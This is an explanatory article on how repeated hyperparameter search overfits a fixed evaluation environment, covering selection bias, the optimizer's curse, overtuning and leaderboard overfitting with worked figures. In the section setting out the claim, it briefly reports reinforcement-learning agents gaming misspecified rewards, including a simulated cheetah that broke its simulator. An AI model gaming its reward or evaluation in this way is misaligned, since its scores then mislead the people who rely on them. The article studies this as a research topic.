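# Overfitting tuned parameters to a fixed evaluation environment

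## Tuned parameters, learned policies and the environment they are scored in

Overfitting tuned parameters to a fixed evaluation environment can happen when people choose the settings of a learning system. The system learns most of its numbers from data or experience, but people must set the others beforehand, such as how fast it learns or how heavily a mistake counts against it. Designers usually try many settings, score each under the same conditions and keep the best. After enough tries, part of the best score may come from quirks of those conditions, and the system then does worse wherever the quirks are missing. The problem affects both models that predict from a fixed data set and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards.

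### Two loops and one simulated warehouse

A robot that carries parcels through a warehouse follows a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes (its position, its laser readings, the shelf it must reach) to what it does (speed up, turn, wait). The policy is typically a neural network. The robot practises in a simulator, where it collects reward points, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that the robot collects more.

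Before practice starts, the designers fix three kinds of value that practice will not change:

- the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the robot weighs the consequences of a move;
- the reward weights, meaning the points for a delivery, the penalty for a collision and the penalty for each second that passes;
- the time limit, after which the robot abandons a delivery and turns to the next parcel.

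A *tuned parameter* is a value set from outside the learning process. Most of the literature uses the term "hyperparameter". Examples include learning rates, the prompts people write for language models, and random seeds, which are the numbers that start a random-number generator. A *configuration* is one complete set of tuned parameters.

Reinforcement learning usually expresses the planning horizon as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, so a delivery 20 steps away counts for about 12% at γ = 0.9 and about 82% at γ = 0.99. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* that although γ is formally part of the task, designers often choose it to make training tractable and then report undiscounted scores.

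Their survey describes the whole procedure as two nested loops. Write λ for a configuration and θ for the numbers inside the policy. The *inner loop* trains a policy under one configuration:

θ*(λ) = the θ that maximises expected discounted reward under λ.

The *outer loop* scores the results and picks among them:

λ̂ = the λ, among those tried, that maximises S(λ; E),

where S(λ; E) is the score of the trained policy θ*(λ) in the environment E. What S measures is the *objective*. For the warehouse it might be the number of parcels delivered in a simulated eight-hour shift. The objective need not match the reward points, which exist to guide learning. E is the *evaluation environment*, and it covers everything in which a configuration earns its score: the floor plan, the physics, the list of orders, the seeds, the length of the shift and the code that counts deliveries, bugs included.

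Five horizons, five values for each of three reward weights, and four time limits make 5 × 5³ × 4 = 2,500 configurations. Each configuration produces its own trained policy, and all of the policies are scored in the same simulated building.

Designers accept this drawback because the settings strongly affect performance. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 sets of recorded behaviour. In 92% of the 731 pairings of algorithm and data set, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. The most influential settings often changed with the data set, so values from one project are a poor guide to the next. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, scores varied no more than they did between seeds, so a search can easily separate good settings from bad ones but may have trouble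 ranking the best.

The values in a configuration also depend on each other. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world by how well the resulting policies did the task. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order).

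The warehouse is invented, but a closely similar real study shows that tuning in a single environment does not always lead to overfitting. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues tuned reward weights for a wheeled robot over 1,000 trials. Each trial trained a new policy in the same simulated floor plan, which measured 23 by 18 metres, and the search kept the weights whose policy best achieved the true goal, such as arriving at a given point. They then tested the result in three much larger buildings that the search had not used. The robot reached its goal in 89% of runs, compared with a score of 0.90 in the training plan, though the tests allowed longer runs. A physical robot also completed its three office runs without a collision. Random noise added to the simulated laser readings may have helped.

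### In-sample and out-of-sample

Performance is *in-sample* when measured in the environment used for selection and *out-of-sample* when measured in environments that played no part in selection. This distinction applies to the configuration as well as the policy, but the configuration is easy to overlook.

Suppose the robot practises on the orders from Monday to Thursday, and the designers score each configuration on Friday's orders. Friday is then a *validation set*, which is data kept out of training and used to compare configurations. But after 2,500 comparisons it is in-sample for the winning configuration, because the designers chose that configuration for its Friday score. An unbiased estimate needs a *held-out test*, say Saturday's orders, which nobody consults until the choice is final.

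Saturday's orders still come from the same building as Friday's. In the standard formal treatment, which *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) follows, the training, validation and test data also all come from a single source. Such a test can reveal that a configuration suited Friday's orders by luck, but not that it suits only this floor plan.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues name the two failures separately in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. In data overfitting, a learned function fits one sample but fails on new data from the same environment. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself, including its design choices, fits one environment but fails in others its designers intended it for.

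The last clause matters, since no configuration works everywhere. Whiteson and colleagues therefore refer performance to a target distribution, the range of environments a system is meant for, each weighted by how likely it is to occur. Customising the robot to the target distribution is fitting, and it is what the designers want. Customising it to the evaluation environment at the expense of the target distribution is overfitting. If the company owns one warehouse and will never move a shelf, a configuration that exploits the exact floor plan is well fitted. If the company plans to sell the robot to forty customers, the same configuration may be overfitted. The size of the problem for a chosen configuration λ̂ is then

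S(λ̂; E) − the average of S(λ̂; E′) over environments E′ from the target distribution.

Changing only the random seeds can produce this gap. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned a standard learning algorithm on Acrobot, a toy task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upright, then tested it on the same task with new seeds. With one search method and a single tuning seed, the chosen configurations had an average score of about 71 on the tuning seed and about 341 on new ones (lower is better). Plain random search with three tuning seeds averaged about 88 in tuning and 99 in testing. The size of the gap thus depends on how the search is run as well as on the task.

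Larger changes give equally mixed results. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) transfers settings between mini-games based on the online game Agar.io. With settings tuned on a different mini-game, the algorithm PPO often collapsed, while DQN's performance hardly changed. A third algorithm, SAC, sometimes did better with transferred settings than with those tuned for the game at hand, a sign that the original search had not found the best settings even for its own environment. In robotics, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) compares policies trained in one physics simulator and tested in another. It attributes the loss in performance mainly to the difference between the simulators and the policy's sensitivity to its configuration.

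### Ordinary overfitting, and overfitting by the outer loop

Overfitting in the ordinary sense happens in the inner loop, where a model with many adjustable numbers trains on a limited set of examples. At first the model learns patterns that hold generally, and its error falls on both the training examples and new ones. Later it starts to fit accidents of the particular examples, so its training error keeps falling while its error on new examples rises. Learned policies can overfit too. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents that all earned the best possible reward in training performed drastically differently when tested.

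The outer loop can produce the same curve. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on every one, step by step, to lower its validation error. Validation error fell throughout, but true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning exploited "meaningless statistical peculiarities of the sample". The inner loop fitted the classifier correctly at each step, so the later rise in true error came from the choice of settings.

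Three things nevertheless set the outer loop apart. First, it usually adjusts few values. The warehouse search has five, while a policy network may hold millions. Tuning fewer values is safer, but even a few leave more room for overfitting than one might expect. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with two tuned parameters to a more flexible version that had a separate scale for every input feature. On a heart-disease data set with 13 features and 170 training cases, the flexible version had 14 tuned parameters. It can imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In the experiment, however, it reached a better validation score but a worse test error, 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple version.

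The outer loop also tends to work without a gradient. Training a network uses the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which gives the direction to adjust all the weights at once. A search over configurations often gets only a single score per trial, and each trial takes a whole training run. This makes the search slow, but it is still vulnerable to a misleading score, because selection only requires ranking the trials and keeping the top one.

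Finally, a person or a separate search program does the fitting. Whiteson and colleagues stress that designers seldom intend to overfit. Designers with a simulator can try any number of learning rates and starting values, and they learn something about the conditions of the final evaluation from each attempt. The simulator can generate unlimited fresh data, which guards against data overfitting but not against environment overfitting. A designer learns nothing about a second building from ten million more simulated orders in the first. In the extreme case, a designer could write the known best policy for a familiar benchmark into the algorithm and beat every competitor that has to learn.

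Trial and error by hand can overfit within a few tries. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward function for a simple task in an hour. The participants tried about four on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did much better under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. This is overfitting to the learning algorithm and its settings, which is a little different from overfitting to an environment. The study also used only one small grid world.

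Researchers used to do this trial and error themselves, jokingly calling it "graduate student descent", but programs now run much of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, trains a policy on each, keeps the best and revises it for the next round. In one round, for a robot arm pressing a button, the best of eight reward functions produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because they mostly adjusted the coefficients, the reward weights in the warehouse example.

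### A line drawn for convenience

Cawley and Talbot observe that designers typically separate learned parameters from tuned ones "for computational convenience". In the classifiers they studied, fast and reliable methods can solve for the learned parameters once the tuned ones are fixed, so it makes sense to put the learned parameters in an inner loop and the tuned ones in an outer loop. Designers can divide the parameters differently. Cawley and Talbot suggest moving some tuned parameters into the inner loop as one way to reduce overfitting in the outer loop. They also tune the remaining ones with gradients in some cases, so tuning without gradients is a convention too.

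The warehouse robot's time limit shows how little the distinction between tuned parameters and learned policies may matter. The designers can run a search and fix the limit at 45 seconds, or they can give the policy an extra action, "abandon this delivery", and train it when to use that action. Either way, the robot may end up giving up after 45 seconds because that happens to work well in this building. The number is stored in a settings file in the first case and spread across the weights of a network in the second, so an inspector who examined only the network would miss it in the first case.

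### The claim in three parts

The claim under examination combines three statements. One could hold while another fails, so each gets its own test in what follows.

1. **Repeated selection favours in-sample exploitation.** The more configurations a search scores in one environment, the more the winner's lead tends to come from peculiarities of that environment. The navigation robot of Chiang and colleagues, which transferred well after 1,000 trials, rules out any version of this that admits no exceptions. What needs testing is how strong the tendency is, and under what conditions it appears.

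2. **The tuned parameters can carry the exploit.** Suppose that no clear route in the simulated warehouse takes longer than 40 seconds. A limit of 45 seconds then costs nothing and frees the robot from traffic jams. In a building with 60-second routes, the same limit makes it abandon every distant parcel. The policy did nothing improper in training, and nobody rewarded it for giving up. Searches have found stranger things than this, among them settings under which a simulated cheetah broke its own simulator. The test is whether such cases really belong to the settings, or whether the policy does the exploiting and the settings merely allow it.

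3. **The result resembles proxy gaming.** Proxy gaming means scoring well on a measured stand-in for a goal in ways that do not serve the goal, a pattern that many people know from Goodhart's law about measures that become targets. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term reward hacking for the version in which reinforcement-learning agents game a badly specified reward, and its authors describe such agents as at risk of "overfitting their objectives". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, bring the two ideas closer still: designers write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, and it may produce unwanted behaviour in scenarios they did not think of.

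The third statement is the most open to dispute. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for simulated humanoids scored above 75% on the benchmark's own measure of walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural, so the measure itself was faulty. In the warehouse, the number of parcels delivered may measure exactly what the owner wants, and the only problem is that the designers measured it in just one building.

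## Why the best score in a search overstates the winner

A search is simplest to analyse when the designers list every configuration before scoring any, as with the grid of 2,500 warehouse settings. No score can then influence what the search tries next. The best score will still be too high on average, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

Write the score of configuration i as

s_i = m_i + e_i,

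where m_i is its true merit, the average it would reach over unlimited evaluation, and e_i is noise. The noise depends on which items happen to be in the test, which seeds the designers use and so on. For a configuration that somebody picks beforehand, the noise averages zero. For the winner it averages more than zero, because a lucky e_i helps a configuration to win.

### A hundred equal configurations

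Suppose designers try 100 configurations of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and score them all on the same 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error, or typical distance from the true accuracy, of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), about 1.26 percentage points. Because the configurations are equally accurate, the winner is just the one that happened to score highest on these items.

If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The winner's expected score is therefore 80 + 2.51 × 1.26, or about 83.2%. On fresh items, the winner would average 80%, like the other 99.

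The average maximum has no exact general formula, but it does have a simple upper bound. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, k the number of configurations, and a any positive number. Then

exp(a · E[max e_i]) ≤ E[exp(a · max e_i)] ≤ Σ E[exp(a · e_i)] = k · exp(a²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because one term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the whole sum. The last step is the standard formula for normal noise. Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives E[max e_i] ≤ (ln k)/a + aσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at a = √(2 ln k)/σ, which leaves

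E[max e_i] ≤ σ√(2 ln k).

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states the same bound and notes that it doesn't require the noise terms to be independent. For 100 configurations, the bound is 83.8%, compared with the exact value of 83.2%. For the two largest searches, the table below uses a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln ln k + 0.942)⁴, from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

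| Configurations tried, all truly 80% accurate | Winner's average luck, in standard errors | Winner's expected score | Score at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| 2,500 | 3.50 | 84.4% | 85.0% |

The first ten configurations inflate the score by 1.9 points, and the next 2,490 add only another 2.5. Even a small search can therefore overstate the winner noticeably, but the overstatement grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. The number of test items has a stronger effect. Increasing the test set from 1,000 to 4,000 items halves the standard error, so the best of 100 configurations would average 81.6%. To keep the overstatement constant, the number of items has to grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of configurations.

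*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) applies this trade-off to investment strategies, which analysts tune by simulating them on past prices. The paper measures success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the variability of the returns. Over one year of prices, the best of ten strategies with no skill will show a ratio of about 1.57 on average, according to the paper's formula for large searches (the exact figure is 1.54). Over five years, the best of about 45 independent strategies with no skill will average a ratio of 1.

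These figures are all rather high because they assume independent scores, whereas configurations scored on the same items tend to fail on the same hard ones. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a small example in which two equally good options each receive an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the best estimate is too high only half the time and the overstatement vanishes. More generally, if every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the noise moves all scores together and cannot affect which one wins. At ρ = 0.5, the winner of the 100 classifiers would score about 82.2%.

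More test items reduce only the noise from sampling items. If true merit means the warehouse robot's average performance across the forty customers' buildings, e_i also contains an *environment-specific gain*, the part of a configuration's score that comes from peculiarities of the evaluation environment and disappears elsewhere. The search selects on a score that combines this gain with merit, so the same arithmetic applies with a larger σ. Averaging out the gain would require scoring in more buildings.

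### When some configurations really are better

Configurations usually differ in merit, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose that true merits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the noise is independent of merit with standard deviation σ. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², of which τ² reflects real differences. The best estimate of a configuration's merit, given its score, is

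E[m_i | s_i] = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (s_i − μ).

*Shrinkage* corrects for noise by pulling every score towards the average. The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of an apparent lead over the average that we should expect to remain on a fresh test, where τ is the standard deviation of the real differences between candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That share is 90% when τ is three times σ and 10% when τ is a third of σ.

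When τ and σ are equal, half the winner's lead over the average is real, on average. Suppose the 100 classifiers have an average accuracy of 80%, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.79 points. The best score averages 84.5%, while the winner's true accuracy averages 82.2%. The winning score is therefore more than two points too high, but the winner is still more than two points better than the average configuration. Without noise, the designers would have reached 83.2%, so the noise lowered the true accuracy of their choice by about one point.

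Shrinkage changes the forecasts, but it can change the ranking, and so the choice, only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, suppose μ = 80% and τ = 2 points. A configuration that scores 86% on 100 items has a standard error of about 4 points and an estimated merit of 81.2%. One that scores 84% on 1,000 items has an estimated merit of 82.9%, so it is the better pick.

The formula needs values for μ and τ, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get such distributions. A search over many configurations partly answers this, because μ and τ can be estimated from its scores. If 100 independent scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.26, the real differences between configurations have a standard deviation of about 1.3. With five configurations, that estimate would be very rough.

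### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general effect in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is mathematically similar. The contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

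The proof needs neither normal noise nor independence. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

s_w − m_w ≥ s_w − m_b ≥ s_b − m_b.

The first inequality holds because m_b is at least as large as m_w, and the second because s_w is at least as large as s_b. The choice of b doesn't depend on the estimates, so s_b − m_b averages zero. The winner's overstatement, s_w − m_w, therefore averages zero or more. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by the shrunken estimates, which removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions are right.

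Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but that the decision itself may be sound (Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*). Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, using estimates with a standard error of 1. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, yet the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. At Δ = 2, the choice is right 92% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.21. The overstatement is largest, at 0.85, when all three options are equal and no choice could be a mistake. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler (2007)) gives these overstatement figures, which replace original ones that were too low.

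Model selection shows the same pattern. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, simulated data sets of 100 points and compared a baseline model with rivals that each used one extra predictor. Only one of the predictors carried any signal. The selected model's score overstated its true performance by a negligible amount when there were two candidates, but with 100 the overstatement stayed substantial until the useful predictor's coefficient exceeded about 0.3. The selected model's true performance, however, was never much worse than that of the best candidate.

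### Meta-overfitting and overtuning

An inflated score and a bad choice therefore need separate measures. Schneider and colleagues define both in terms of error, so that lower is better. The *incumbent* λ*_t is the configuration with the lowest validation error after t trials. Write val(λ) for a configuration's validation error and test(λ) for its true error on new data from the same source. *Meta-overfitting* is the gap between the two for the current incumbent:

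test(λ*_t) − val(λ*_t).

*Overtuning* compares the incumbent's true error with the lowest true error among all incumbents so far:

test(λ*_t) − min test(λ*_t′), taken over t′ ≤ t.

It is positive when the search replaced a truly better configuration with one that only looked better. The first two rows below come from an example by Schneider and colleagues, and the third continues it.

| Trial | Validation error | True error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
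|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

On the second trial, meta-overfitting grows, but the new incumbent is truly better than the old one. On the third trial, the search selects a configuration that is truly worse than the incumbent it replaces. Overtuning requires some meta-overfitting, because the search would never select a worse configuration if validation errors matched the true errors. But meta-overfitting does not always cause overtuning, since the ranking stays the same if the gap between validation and true error is equal for every configuration.

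To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration. In the table, this *relative overtuning* is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so the last step lost 40% of the gain. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration truly worse than the first.

Overtuning depends on the order of the trials. If the configuration with the best validation error comes first, it remains the incumbent throughout and overtuning is zero, even if the search later tries and rejects one with a lower true error. For this reason Schneider and colleagues also define *test regret*, which compares the final choice with every configuration tried. A search with low overtuning can also still perform poorly. A search that tries a single configuration with a true error of 0.35 cannot overtune, but it does worse than one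 that reaches 0.20 and ends at 0.22.

Under the noise model, more searching can also make the chosen configuration worse on average if weaker configurations are noisier. If all configurations are equally noisy, a higher score always implies a higher expected merit, so trying more of them helps on average, however slowly, though a single search may still overtune by bad luck. Suppose instead that half the configurations have a true merit of 80 with a noise of 1 point, and half have a merit of 78 with a noise of 4 points. If a search tries one of each, it picks the worse one about 31% of the time. If it tries a hundred of each, the top score is about 88 among the noisier configurations and about 82.5 among the others, so the search picks a worse configuration almost every time. In reinforcement learning, designers could run into this if they train each configuration only once and some settings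 give results that vary strongly between training runs.

### Early experiments with classifiers

Cawley and Talbot gave an early demonstration in 2010 that tuning can make the result worse. In their experiment, the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 tuning steps. The calculation above doesn't apply exactly, because each step of their search built on earlier scores, but they traced the problem to the same source, the variance of the validation score. The expected squared error of such a score is its squared bias plus its variance. Researchers had often praised validation methods for low bias, but bias matters little when the only task is to rank configurations, because a score that is wrong by the same amount for every configuration still ranks them correctly.

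One experiment used a single training set of 256 points and 100 different validation sets of 64 points to show the effect of variance. The validation error was about right on average, but the settings it selected varied between validation sets, and the resulting classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256 points, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

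The heart-disease result, in which a flexible classifier lost to a simpler one despite a better validation score, was one of 13 benchmark comparisons made to check whether the problem occurred outside artificial data. The simpler classifier had a significantly lower test error in most of them, and the flexible one did in only one.

They were also concerned about how researchers reported results. Some tuned their settings once on all the data and only then split it to estimate the error, so the settings were already partly fitted to the test cases. This made the error look lower on all 13 data sets, and clearly lower on 11. On breast-cancer data, the error was 26.3%, compared with 27.5% when researchers tuned afresh within each split. Such differences were often as large as those between competing algorithms, so a biased protocol could change which method seemed best. These classifiers predate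 the spread of deep learning and were trained on between 140 and 1,300 cases, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger systems.

### How often tuning goes wrong

The broadest measurement is the 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues of seven published collections of tuning data. It suits the calculation above well because the searches they counted used random configurations or a fixed grid, so no score influenced the next trial. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In another 10%, the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. About 10% showed severe overtuning, where the final configuration had worse true performance than the first or default one.

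These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs, in which no incumbent improved the true score by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when there is hardly any. The severe cases thus make up about 6% of all runs. That figure may be too low, since the omitted runs include those in which the first configuration had the best true score and every later change of incumbent did harm. On the other hand, relative overtuning can be large even when tuning had little to gain.

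The amount of overtuning also differed greatly between collections. One, which tuned small neural networks, showed almost none. In two others, more than half the runs overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely.

To find out what drives these differences, Schneider and colleagues examined one set of 14,400 runs in detail. Each run tried 500 random configurations on one of ten classification tasks. Their statistical model leaves out interactions between factors, so its estimates are approximate.

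With 5,000 observations instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about half as high, and when overtuning did occur, it was about a third smaller.

Scoring each configuration on several splits of the data instead of one reduced both the frequency and the size of overtuning. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, the most thorough method tested, reduced each by almost 40%.

The choice of metric had mixed effects on overtuning. Tuning for log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, led to overtuning slightly more often than tuning for accuracy, but its typical size was less than half as large. Tuning for ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, doubled the odds of overtuning compared with accuracy and reduced its size by about a fifth. In several of the other collections, overtuning was both more likely and larger when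 tuning for accuracy.

Flexible learning algorithms overtuned more than a simple linear model. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for the linear model.

**Length of the search.** The odds of overtuning rose over most of the 500 trials and then levelled off.

The same data allow a rough check of the noise calculation. With 500 observations, a single 80/20 split and accuracy as the metric, the linear model's average meta-overfitting after 500 trials was about 3 percentage points. Each configuration's score came from only 100 validation items, so the standard error would be about 4 points at 80% accuracy. With 500 equal and independent configurations, the overstatement would then be about 12 points, four times the actual gap. Configurations of a linear model make many of the same mistakes and also differ in merit, both of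 which reduce the overstatement. Schneider and colleagues also retrained each model on all 500 observations before testing it, which narrows the gap further. The formula for equal configurations is therefore more useful for estimating how large the overstatement could get than for predicting its actual size.

Meta-overfitting and overtuning can move in opposite directions. Schneider and colleagues examined runs that scored each configuration on a single validation split, with ROC AUC as the metric. Drawing a new split for every configuration widened the gap between validation and true error, but overtuning fell and the final configurations had lower true error.

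The choice of search method had a smaller effect. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two programs that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration, giving each method 250 trials. Both programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did. One of them also found configurations that were truly better on average.

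## Search that reacts to earlier scores

The calculations for grids and random search assume that the list of configurations doesn't depend on the scores. Most tuning is instead an *adaptive search*, in which earlier scores influence which configurations come next. A designer who sees that a longer planning horizon helped the warehouse robot will try an even longer one, and many tuning programs do the same automatically. Every score carries a little information about the particular test items, and an adaptive search can accumulate it.

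Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for a fixed list. If k classifiers exist before anyone scores them on n test items, then

P(some score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Solving for ε gives an error of order √(ln k / n), the same slow growth as for the best of k equal configurations. The bound adds up the k classifiers' probabilities of a large error, and it holds only if the test items did not influence which classifiers are in the list.

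In an adaptive search, the tenth classifier depends on the first nine scores, so different test items might have led to a different tenth classifier. The bound then has to cover every classifier the search could have reached. Even if each score gave only a yes or no answer, k answers could lead to 2^k final classifiers. With 2^k in place of k, the logarithm becomes k ln 2, and the bound on the error grows to the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt used an attack to show that errors of this size can occur.

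### A leaderboard attack with random labels

Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions, gives contestants the test items without their labels. Contestants submit a list of guessed labels. A public leaderboard shows each list's score on one part of the test set, and the other part decides the final ranking. Suppose there are two possible labels and n items count towards the public score. The attack ignores the items altogether:

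1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the public labels right.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The lists above half beat it by about 0.4/√n on average, so each kept list is very slightly better than a coin flip on every item that counts. About k/2 lists remain. When they vote, the average lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of lists, but the random variation in that lead grows only with its square root. The vote therefore scores about

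1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

as long as k is well below n. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n) with probability 2/3.

The table applies this calculation to a public set of 4,000 labels, the size they used in their experiment. It compares the vote with the best of the same k random lists, which is the result of choosing from a fixed list.

| Random lists submitted | Public score of the best list | Public score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
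|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

With ten lists the vote has no advantage, but with 1,000 its score exceeds its true accuracy by more than four times as much as the best single list's does. To reach 61.1% by luck alone, a contestant would need more than 10^42 random lists.

The attacker can write the k random lists in advance, so only the final submission depends on earlier scores. One such submission is enough because it combines the information from all of those scores. The attacker also doesn't need to know which items count toward the public score. In the experiment, the test set had 12,000 labels, and the final list remained no better than chance on the 8,000 not used for the public score. Rounding the scores would help only if it were coarse, because the attack tolerates errors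 of up to 1/√n, or about 0.016 here. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

Even an ordinary analysis can overfit to held-out data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables, all pure noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the strongest 500 into a simple classifier. When the analyst scored this classifier on the same held-out data, it appeared to be over 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have fixed this, because the same cases would still have been used both to pick the variables and to test the result.

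### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues let the analyst reuse held-out data, but only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a classifier's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

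The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. The noise limits how much any single held-out case can affect the answers, so an analyst cannot learn much about individual cases. In theory, the number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit the training data too often. In the noise simulation, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

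Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competitions. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best score by a set margin η, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions the contestant makes. Everything the contestant learned can therefore be recorded by listing the position and value of each improvement, which takes far fewer than k bits when the number of submissions, k, is large. Counting the possible records gives an error bound of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for a suitable margin, where n is the number of test examples. No method can do better than order √(ln k / n), so the Ladder is not far from the best possible, and its error grows much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) of an ordinary leaderboard.

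A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin withstood even an attack adapted to it. Each improvement raises the score that the next must beat, so k random lists produce only about ln k improvements, too few for an effective vote. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The competition had seen little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

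The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and a contestant learns nothing about a submission that narrowly fails to beat it. It also assumes one account per contestant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), with M accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to M. The same problem would presumably arise if several teams tuned on one validation set and shared their results.

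### Rechecking heavily used benchmarks

These results describe the worst that an adaptive search could do. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of years of real tuning. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could.

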